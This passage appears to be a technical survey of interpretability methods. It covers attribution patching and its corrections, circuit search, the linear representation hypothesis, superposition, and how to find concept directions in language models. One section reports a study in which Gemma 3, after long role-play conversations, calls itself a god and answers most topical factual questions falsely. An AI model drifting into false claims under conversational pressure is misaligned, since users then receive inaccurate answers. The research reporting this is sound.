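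Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\*, which makes two changes to attribution patching. The first deals with saturated attention. For each patched query or key, AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate the effect of the change in those weights. In the sigmoid example, it would start from the true change of 0.995. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

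The second repair deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output measure by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation, which raises the neuron's average and makes it less likely to be missed.

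In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, these repairs reduced the number of important components that attribution patching missed. The second repair helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because an effect that cancels on one prompt often doesn't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP\* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

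### Following the curve with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a more general remedy. It averages the gradient at several points between a and a + δ instead of using only the gradient at a. For the sigmoid patch from −6 to 6, four evenly spaced points (−4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5) give an estimate of 0.96. As the number of points increases, the estimate approaches the exact effect of patching the component.

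The computation required grows with the number of integration points and components. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that using ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching needs only one forward pass per head, so integrating separately for each head makes little sense as a way to save computation.

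A variant that uses less compute moves all activations from clean to corrupted values together, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components. Researchers call it EAP-IG when they apply it to connections between components. Its scores measure something different from the effect of patching one component alone, because every other component changes at the same time.

### Searching for circuits with gradients

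Gradients save even more work when a researcher scores connections. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them between its heads, MLP layers, input and output. Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores each connection by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. The method then keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

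Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an automated search that tests connections by exact patching and removes those with little effect. They judged each method by how well it recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP did better on two of three tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence.

EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, exact effects and EAP scores were only weakly related (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.53, which suggests that EAP typically made effects look about twice as large as they were. For the worst outliers, the output changed quickly at the start of the patch and then levelled off, as in the sigmoid patch from 0 to 6. A search can still work despite such errors as long as the important connections rank near the top. Running ACDC on the connections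 that EAP had kept improved the result further, and Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP first and then ACDC.

### Errors from the rest of the network

AtP\* recomputes only the first nonlinear step after a query or key. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching arises further downstream, in the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. They add the next term of the Taylor series:

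M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, so the second term measures how much M curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

To find where the curvature comes from, the researchers examined the inputs to MLP neurons. A neuron applies a function f to its input z, so its local curvature is f″(z). Across three model families, the curvature of the final output measure was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the local curvature to correct the gradient-based estimates led to errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

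This is good evidence against correcting neuron scores with local curvature, but weaker evidence about AtP\*. Zhang and Wang had to reimplement AtP\* from its description, and they compared it on neurons and head outputs, whereas its attention repair is meant for queries and keys.

Their reliability score divides the second-order term by the original estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|.

If R is 0.1, the second-order term would change the estimate by a tenth, but if R is near 1, the term could double the estimate or cancel it. In GPT-2 small, previous token head 4.11 (which the paper labels a duplicate token head) had the seventh-largest exact effect on the indirect object task, 0.77. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. The head's R was 1.32, which clearly indicated that the estimate could be unreliable. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate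 to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

One can compute this term without forming the whole Hessian, which would be enormous. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. When a single correction isn't enough, Zhang and Wang split the patch into K smaller steps and correct each one. In theory, this reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

The sigmoid illustrates the limits of both the score R and the correction. For the patch from −6 to 6, R is about 6, which indicates that the estimate is unreliable. One correction raises the estimate only from 0.03 to 0.21, while five steps give 0.99. For the patch from 0 to 6, R is zero because the curvature at the starting point is zero, yet the estimate is three times too large. A low R therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, since it reflects the curvature only where the patch begins.

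The score was a rough filter in practice as well. Zhang and Wang tested a threshold of 0.3 on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. It flagged 40% of these components, including 89% of those with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large.

The table shows how much the correction helped. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

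| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, year ranges | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
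| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On the factual tasks, the errors remained large even with five steps, and integrated gradients left almost the same error on Gemma-2-2B (40.6%). Both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, so something other than the curvature they correct may be causing the remaining error.

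More accurate estimates don't necessarily change the shortlist of components much. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 95% of the top 20 heads, and the corrected version found all of them. The overall rankings hardly changed in most of the models tested. The largest of these models has 9 billion parameters, and the experiments mostly change a single token.

### What the correction costs

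A more serious objection is that calculating R already requires the second-order term, so anyone who knows R can apply the single correction with no extra computation. Flagging components saves computation only if the next step takes more work, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction and ten for five steps, while an exact patch of that head takes one forward pass. They also describe computing Hδ for all components together, which took only 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching in Pythia-410M. But this combined product mixes the components, so it doesn't quite give the correction for patching one component alone. With two components, the first one's share is ½(δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂), and the second term arises only when both change at once.

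In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) later timed these options against exact patching on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Correcting 256 neurons once each took about 19 seconds per layer, and four-step corrections took about 132 seconds. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, which a GPU can process in batches. For a shortlist of neurons or heads, exact patching therefore looks faster and more accurate than the second-order correction.

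### Calibrating on a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues use exact patches to correct the estimates for components they don't patch. Many estimates on the same prompt err in the same direction, so their method, Guided-AP, patches 64 neurons spread across the range of estimated effects, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. It then uses another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

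Zhang and colleagues compared this with using the same amount of time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The 64 neurons have to be representative. When they took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error on indirect objects in Gemma nearly doubled.

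Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual prompts, corrections learned from 50 earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. On indirect-object prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, perhaps because the corrections came mostly from prompts on which a head's estimate was unusually large. In analyses of 100 prompts, using the time for additional exact patches worked better than learning which heads to patch exactly.

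Guided-AP mainly improves the many small effect estimates. Guided-AP and the simpler approach both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a shortlist gains little from Guided-AP. It is more useful for estimating effect sizes across a whole layer.

Other methods change the backward pass. GIM, for example, modifies how gradients pass through attention's softmax. Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of the most important heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but it is designed to find faithful circuits, not to estimate these effects.

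### Linear response and linear encoding

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly as an activation moves from one value to another. This assumption neither implies nor follows from the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns how activations encode concepts.

Linear encoding of a concept is neither necessary nor sufficient for attribution patching to be accurate. Suppose a model encodes a concept's strength c as c times a direction u, and a later head's attention weight is σ(c). Attribution patching fails when c goes from −6 to 6, because the gradient at −6 is close to zero while the weight rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Now suppose a concept is present when two coordinates of an activation have opposite signs, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and absent when the signs match. No single direction separates the two cases. But if the output measure is 3 times the first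 coordinate plus the second, attribution patching is exact for every patch, because the output is linear in the activation.

How closely gradient estimates agree with exact patching is therefore not evidence for or against a concept having a direction. Exact patching doesn't require a model's output to change linearly with its activations, and Nanda notes that it should also work if the model's representations aren't linear.

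### From screening to exact patching

In a large model, a researcher can combine these methods in the following order:

1. **Screen all the small components.** Run attribution patching on heads or neurons with the logit difference as the output measure. Average the absolute scores over prompt pairs, so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel. Whole layers and residual streams are fewer and less suited to gradients, so it is usually better to patch them exactly from the start.
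2. **Flag doubtful scores.** For queries and keys, recompute the attention weights and look for large changes. Where Hessian-vector products are affordable, also flag components with R above about 0.3. Components just below the cutoff deserve a check whatever their R.
3. **Patch the shortlist exactly.** Start with the largest estimates, include the flagged components, and continue down the list until the exact effects become negligible. Report these exact effects instead of the estimates.
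4. **Test what is left.** Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. This gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the screen could have missed, provided that the effects of the patched components roughly add up.

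## Deciding whether a concept is represented linearly

A researcher who wants to attribute behaviour to a direction instead of a whole component has to check, for each concept, that the model encodes it linearly. "Linear" has several meanings, and a concept can meet one but not another.

### Several claims under one name

The term "linear representation hypothesis" became common only recently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Some of these papers claim that networks encode every feature, meaning any property of the input that a researcher looks for in the activations, as a direction. Others claim this only for some features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three narrower claims about a single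 concept, listed in the last three rows of the table.

| Form | Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The network encodes every feature it uses as a direction | One feature that no direction captures |
| Weak | The network encodes some features as directions | None, because a failed case may not be one of the "some" |
| Subspace | The differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen", all point the same way | Matched pairs align no better than random pairs |
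| Measurement | A linear probe can read the concept | Linear probes fail where non-linear ones succeed |
| Intervention | Adding a vector changes this concept and no other | The vector has no effect, or changes other concepts too |

Most researchers have the weak form of the hypothesis in mind, and Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute it. They also warn that a result in one case is weak evidence about others. Vector arithmetic on GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

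Before testing whether a model represents a feature linearly, researchers should specify the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. Let y(x) be the feature's correct value for input x, and h(x) the activation at the chosen location. The model encodes the feature linearly there if, for some matrix W and offset b, W·h(x) + b predicts y(x) with an average error no larger than a stated tolerance. To show that the model also uses this information, researchers must intervene and check that the output changes as predicted.

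Stated this way, the hypothesis can be false, but it is no longer a general law. A positive result for sentiment in the middle layers of one model doesn't justify using linear methods for another feature in another model. Lee and colleagues criticise the many papers that justify linear tools by citing the hypothesis without testing it in their own setting.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues showed how their three claims are related in the last layer. There, the logit of a word is w·h, where w is the word's unembedding vector and h is the final residual stream. Suppose the subspace claim holds for gender, so that w_queen − w_king, w_woman − w_man and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector g. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal the difference between their logits, (w_queen − w_king)·h, which is a positive multiple of g·h. So g works as a linear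 probe for gender, as the measurement claim requires.

The best vector for changing a concept can point in a different direction from the best vector for reading it. Adding a vector v to h changes the gender log-odds in proportion to v·g, where g is the vector that reads gender from h. If g_lang is the corresponding vector for English versus French, the edit also changes the language log-odds unless v·g_lang = 0. For example, if g = (1, 0) and g_lang = (1, 1), adding g raises both log-odds, while adding (1, −1) raises only the gender log-odds.

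The two would be the same if g and g_lang were orthogonal, but we have no reason to expect training to make them orthogonal. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every h by the inverse of A's transpose, the logits stay the same but the angles between concepts can change. Training depends only on the model's probabilities, so it doesn't determine these angles.

Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb. They choose the matrix M so that ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ = 0 for any two causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary independently. Gender and English versus French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The concepts English versus French and English versus Russian are not separable from each other. In the example above, a suitable M has rows (1,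 −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying g by M gives (1, −1), the vector that changes only gender. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product converts reading vectors into intervention vectors in this way, provided there are enough separable concepts.

To estimate M, the matrix that defines its inner product, "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" assumes that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This assumption doesn't quite determine M. The paper chooses the simplest remaining option, M = Cov(w)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, without giving a further argument for it.

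"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, the difference between the vectors for two matched words aligned much better with the average difference for the other pairs than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not.

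The method needs pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs and that one pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, are also playing cards. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

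### Why the theorems stop at the last layer

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why training would produce parallel differences. In their simplified model of language, each word corresponds to a set of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of these but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty but leaves the gender open.

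Linearity could arise in two ways. First, suppose the model has learned that the odds of "male" against "female" are the same in every context that leaves gender open. The differences between the vectors for matched words must then be parallel, at least within the space that those contexts span. Second, some contexts settle gender, and the model has to give words of the wrong gender a probability near zero. Learning this means separating two classes, and gradient descent on such a problem tends towards the direction that separates them with the widest margin. If the context vectors are held fixed, the differences for all matched pairs converge on that direction.

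Both papers rely on the log-odds being a dot product with h, which is true only when h is the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies. Attention, MLP layers and normalisation come between an earlier layer and the output, so the proofs don't cover the intermediate activations that researchers usually patch. Park and colleagues explicitly exclude these activations.

The experimental evidence doesn't match the theory well either. According to Lee and colleagues, experiments consistently find the clearest linear encoding in the middle layers, where the theorems don't apply, and most often find non-linear encoding in the last layer. They consider the reason an open problem.

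### Does orthogonality show anything?

Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal to one another. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that their inner product reflects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that almost anything would look orthogonal under the same procedure. It reran the code from the follow-up paper on hierarchical concepts, but used made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories were about as orthogonal as the real ones. Joy and sadness were too, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The pattern appeared even with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

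Using Cov(w)⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, which means transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented category would pass the test. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are still nearly orthogonal. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022, which corresponds to about 1.3 degrees. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) computed such a baseline for small random subspaces of a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions and got 88.7 degrees. An angle near 90 degrees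 is therefore informative only if it differs from the angle between random directions.

Park et al. responded to the objection by comparing real parent categories with random ones. If v_mammal equals v_animal plus an orthogonal refinement, then v_mammal − v_animal should be orthogonal to v_animal. They found that it nearly was, but not when they replaced v_animal with a random vector. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial because a random vector r is nearly orthogonal to v_mammal, so (v_mammal − r)·r is close to −‖r‖², which can't be zero. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that the animal direction was computed partly from mammal words, which builds in some overlap.

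The objection is convincing about orthogonality, but it doesn't affect the evidence from matched word pairs, because Park and colleagues compared those with random pairs. They also found that related concepts, such as different verb forms, were noticeably less orthogonal than unrelated ones, a difference that chance alone wouldn't produce.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet, a database of relations between words, tend to occur near each other in text. From this they prove that the main axes of variation in word embeddings should separate broad categories first, such as animals from plants, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They find this order in word2vec, a simple method that learns from co-occurrence, and in the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. So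 the hierarchical geometry is real, but a model can acquire it from word statistics without any mechanism for reasoning about categories.

### Superposition

If every concept needed its own orthogonal direction, a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions could hold only 4,000 concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, models store many more by using directions that overlap slightly. This can work because any one text involves only a few of the concepts, so few of the overlaps matter at once.

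Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ its representation vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ, such that bᵢ·h is within a tolerance ε of zᵢ.

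Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat, with both strengths equal to 1, gives the activation (1.6, 0.8). Its projection on the cat vector is 1.6, which overstates the strength of "cat" because the happy vector contributes 0.6. Its dot product with the probe vector (1, −0.75) is 1, the correct value, because this probe vector is orthogonal to the happy vector. In general, a feature's probe vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors. It doesn't have to be orthogonal to their probe vectors, and the representation vectors don't have to be orthogonal to one another.

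If a model has more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. How many dimensions d does the model need to represent m features when at most k are active at once?

| How later layers read the features | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| By any method, including non-linear ones | d = O(k log(m/k)) is enough |
| By linear probes | d = O(k² log m) is enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) is necessary |

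The bounds for linear probes are for a fixed ε, and the lower bound is proved only when ε isn't too small. To get the upper bound, Garg and colleagues choose random vectors whose overlaps are all below ε/k. At most k features are active, so the total interference stays below ε. For the lower bound, they show that with fewer dimensions, some probe must respond to many other features with the same sign, and these errors add up to more than ε.

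The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions whether later layers read them linearly or non-linearly, so superposition is possible in principle even if all reading is linear. But ignoring constants and logarithms, doubling the number of active features doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear reading and quadruples those needed for linear reading. Adding an offset and an activation function to each probe doesn't reduce the dimensions needed by much.

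These results concern what some set of vectors could achieve, not what trained models do. They show that a model could still store a feature as a direction when a linear probe for it fails, because interference can hide the feature. They also show that a feature's representation vector and probe vector can be almost orthogonal, but this requires long vectors. If all the vectors have a length close to 1 and the tolerance is small, the two nearly coincide.

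Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and vectors added to activations transform differently under a change of coordinates. If we replace every activation h by Ah, we have to multiply an added vector by A, but a probe by the inverse transpose of A. Both are lists of d numbers, so it is easy to use one as the other, but doing so assumes a particular inner product.

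### Othello and the choice of feature

Some of the best-known evidence for linear encoding comes from work on the board game Othello, although the first results seemed to be evidence against it. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from the preceding moves, without showing it the board. The paper reports that non-linear probes could recover the state of the board from the activations, while linear probes did poorly.

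In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same eight-layer model with different labels. They labelled each square "mine" if it held a disc of the player about to move, "yours" if it held a disc of the opponent, and empty otherwise, instead of black, white or empty.

| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
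| Always guess the square's most likely state | 61.8% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9–99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies for mine and yours, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc is black when the two signs match. As in the earlier example with two coordinates, no single direction separates matching signs from opposite ones, so a linear probe for colour fails, while a non-linear probe can succeed.

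Besides making a linear probe work, the new labels led to predictions that Nanda and colleagues could check. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream changed which moves the model treated as legal, about as reliably as an earlier, more complicated non-linear edit. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Researchers might be able to defend the hypothesis against any failure by relabelling the feature until a linear probe works, but a label chosen only for that reason would be unlikely to pass these tests.

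### Relations and hierarchies

Whether an encoding is linear can also depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on relations such as the one between a country and its capital, in GPT-J and the open model OLMo 7B. The test was whether a single matrix W and offset b, the same for every country, could turn the activation for the country into the activation for its capital:

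h_object = W·h_subject + b.

Tests for a linear encoding tended to succeed for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but failed for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models can recall both kinds of fact well, so a model can evidently store a relation without encoding it linearly. It is not yet known whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear encoding.

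A matrix is also much more flexible than a direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* used matrices of this kind to predict which category an item belongs to. The information occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions of hidden states that have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, and the subspace differed between domains such as places and organisms. The encoding in the middle layers is linear, but a single direction couldn't capture it.

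### Circles, spirals and shells

Other features have a shape that a single direction can't describe. Lee and colleagues list several:

- **Circles.** GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle.
- **Spirals.** GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B place the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral, and Llama 3 70B does the same with the elements of the periodic table.
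- **Concentric shells.** Gated recurrent units, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, encode features such as a token's position by distance from a centre instead of by direction.

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle. This arrangement satisfies some forms of the linear representation hypothesis and violates others. Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection onto the direction that points to Monday, so that projection doesn't distinguish them. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday both mean "one day later", but their directions differ by 154 degrees, so adding a single vector can't move every day forward by one. But a linear probe with one output per day can identify all seven days perfectly, because each day has the largest projection onto its own direction.

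Yao and colleagues argue that such cases are compatible with linearity in a broader sense, since the circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, and that a claim of linearity should state the number of dimensions. A researcher who wants to patch the day of the week should therefore swap the activation's component in a plane rather than along a single line. The broader sense is useful only if the subspace is small. Every feature lies in some subspace, if necessary the whole activation space, so a claim with no limit on the number of dimensions would be true of every feature.

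Shells are a more serious exception. If one value of a feature lies on an inner sphere and another on an outer sphere around it, no linear probe can separate them, however many dimensions the spheres occupy. The known example comes from recurrent networks, so it refutes the strong hypothesis for neural networks in general but doesn't show that transformers represent features this way.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

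A direction that passes every test on one set of prompts can still mislead on another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, mostly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. To measure how well it worked, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer to each question from its score for the true one, then added up the differences to get a margin. A negative margin means the probe scored the false answers as more factual overall.

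In a first test, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. They therefore retrained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, to find a direction that tracked truth in both.

This more robust direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation turned negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

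| Questions | Accuracy without a conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

(For the consciousness questions, accuracy means agreement with the answers that the researchers counted as factual, such as denying subjective experience.)

Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it hadn't. They got similar results when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent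 in the 4-billion-parameter version.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the activations adapt to the role the model is playing, and doubt that its underlying knowledge changes. The results don't contradict linear encoding, because a strongly negative margin means that true and false answers are still separated along the same direction, but have switched sides. The model may re-encode truth as the conversation goes on, or the direction may have always represented something like "what this speaker would say" instead of truth. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also cover only a few conversations, and they measure the direction after the model has received the answer, so they don't show that the direction affects what the model says.

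The main risk in patching or editing along a direction is getting the sign wrong. In separate steering tests, the same edit sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Checking the direction on general questions wouldn't have revealed this, because it stayed stable on those. Researchers need to check it on questions about the topic at hand, in the context where they intend to use it.

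Further training can also change a concept's direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The directions that separated reasoning questions from factual ones before and after training had a cosine similarity of only about 0.45, although a newly trained probe still separated the two groups almost perfectly. A classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96% accuracy, so the direction may track vocabulary more than reasoning. A direction found in one version of a model needs to be estimated again after further training.

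## Finding a direction and attributing it to components

A researcher who has found a direction for sentiment may want to know how much of a model's positive verdict on a film comes from one particular head. Linear encoding alone doesn't tell her. She needs four premises:

1. The concept varies along a single direction u, so the projection u·h measures its strength in an activation h.
2. The residual stream is the sum of what the components write to it, so u·h is the sum of their projections on u.
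3. Later components respond to the concept by reading u·h.
4. Changing u·h changes this concept and no other.

If all four premises are true, a head's projection on u is the amount of the concept that the head supplies. Any of them can be false, and each false premise leads to a different error.

A direction can predict a concept perfectly even when the activation also stores the concept in other directions. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a value y twice, so that the activation is h = (y, y). A probe may use only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. Attribution based on the first probe would miss a component that writes only to the second coordinate. Some concepts may also have no single direction. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and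 McCoy (2026) point out that if an activation is only a sum of vectors for the numbers in a sequence, then 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same activation. To distinguish them, a model has to combine each number with its position, so "7" may have a different direction in each position.

The architecture of most current language models guarantees that component outputs add up in the residual stream. This guarantee fails if the model rescales the stream itself after each layer, as the small bracket-closing models of Sharma and colleagues do. Even when the outputs add up, a later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote.

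Later components read the stream through dot products, but the vector they use may differ from u. In the earlier example, "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0), "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), and a later component reads "cat" with (1, −0.75). A head that writes the "happy" vector has a projection of 0.6 on the "cat" direction, but its dot product with the later component's reading vector is 0. Projection would therefore wrongly attribute "cat" to this head.

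If changing u·h also changes another concept, the change in behaviour may be due to that concept instead. For example, if a sentiment direction partly encodes formality, attribution along it would pick out heads that track formality.

### Ways to find a direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared several methods for finding a direction that separates positive adjectives from negative ones. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective in prompts like "I thought this movie was fantastic, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". The table also includes sparse autoencoders, which they didn't test.

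| Method | Direction | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Average positive activation minus average negative activation | Labels | Includes anything else that differs between the groups |
| Linear probe | Weights of a classifier | Labels | Finds a good way to read the concept, which may be a poor way to change it |
| Principal components | The axis along which the activations vary most | No labels | The largest variation may have nothing to do with the concept |
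| Sparse autoencoder | One direction from a large learned set | Many activations, and a way to choose the feature | The concept may be split across features or missing |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | The direction whose patching best produces a wanted output | Prompt pairs and gradients through the model | May find a direction that the model doesn't normally use |

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means and the probe gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The first principal component had a similarity of 0.95 with the difference of means, and the DAS direction had 0.87. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods all approximate one sentiment direction. The directions agree far more than chance would predict, but a similarity of 0.87 still corresponds to an angle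 of about 30 degrees.

The difference of means and the probe may not agree so well, because they estimate different things. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, a 2025 paper on image models, treats classifier weights as an estimate of how to read a concept and the difference of means as an estimate of how the network writes it. Suppose half of the texts about cats are happy, and so are half of the other texts. The difference of means is then the cat vector, (1, 0), while a probe should learn a multiple of (1, −0.75). If instead 80% of the cat texts and 20% of the others are happy, the difference of means also includes 0.6 times the happy vector, (0.6, 0.8). It becomes (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48), which mixes the two concepts.

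For concepts with more than two values, *MAxBench* (2026) extends the difference of means by computing the differences between all pairs of classes and keeping the main directions among them. Sparse autoencoders do not require researchers to name the concept in advance, but they have done poorly at locating concepts that researchers already have in mind. In the tests in *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark paper, DAS gave the best results, while features from sparse autoencoders and principal components were generally no better than the plain coordinates of the activation.

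### Patching along a direction

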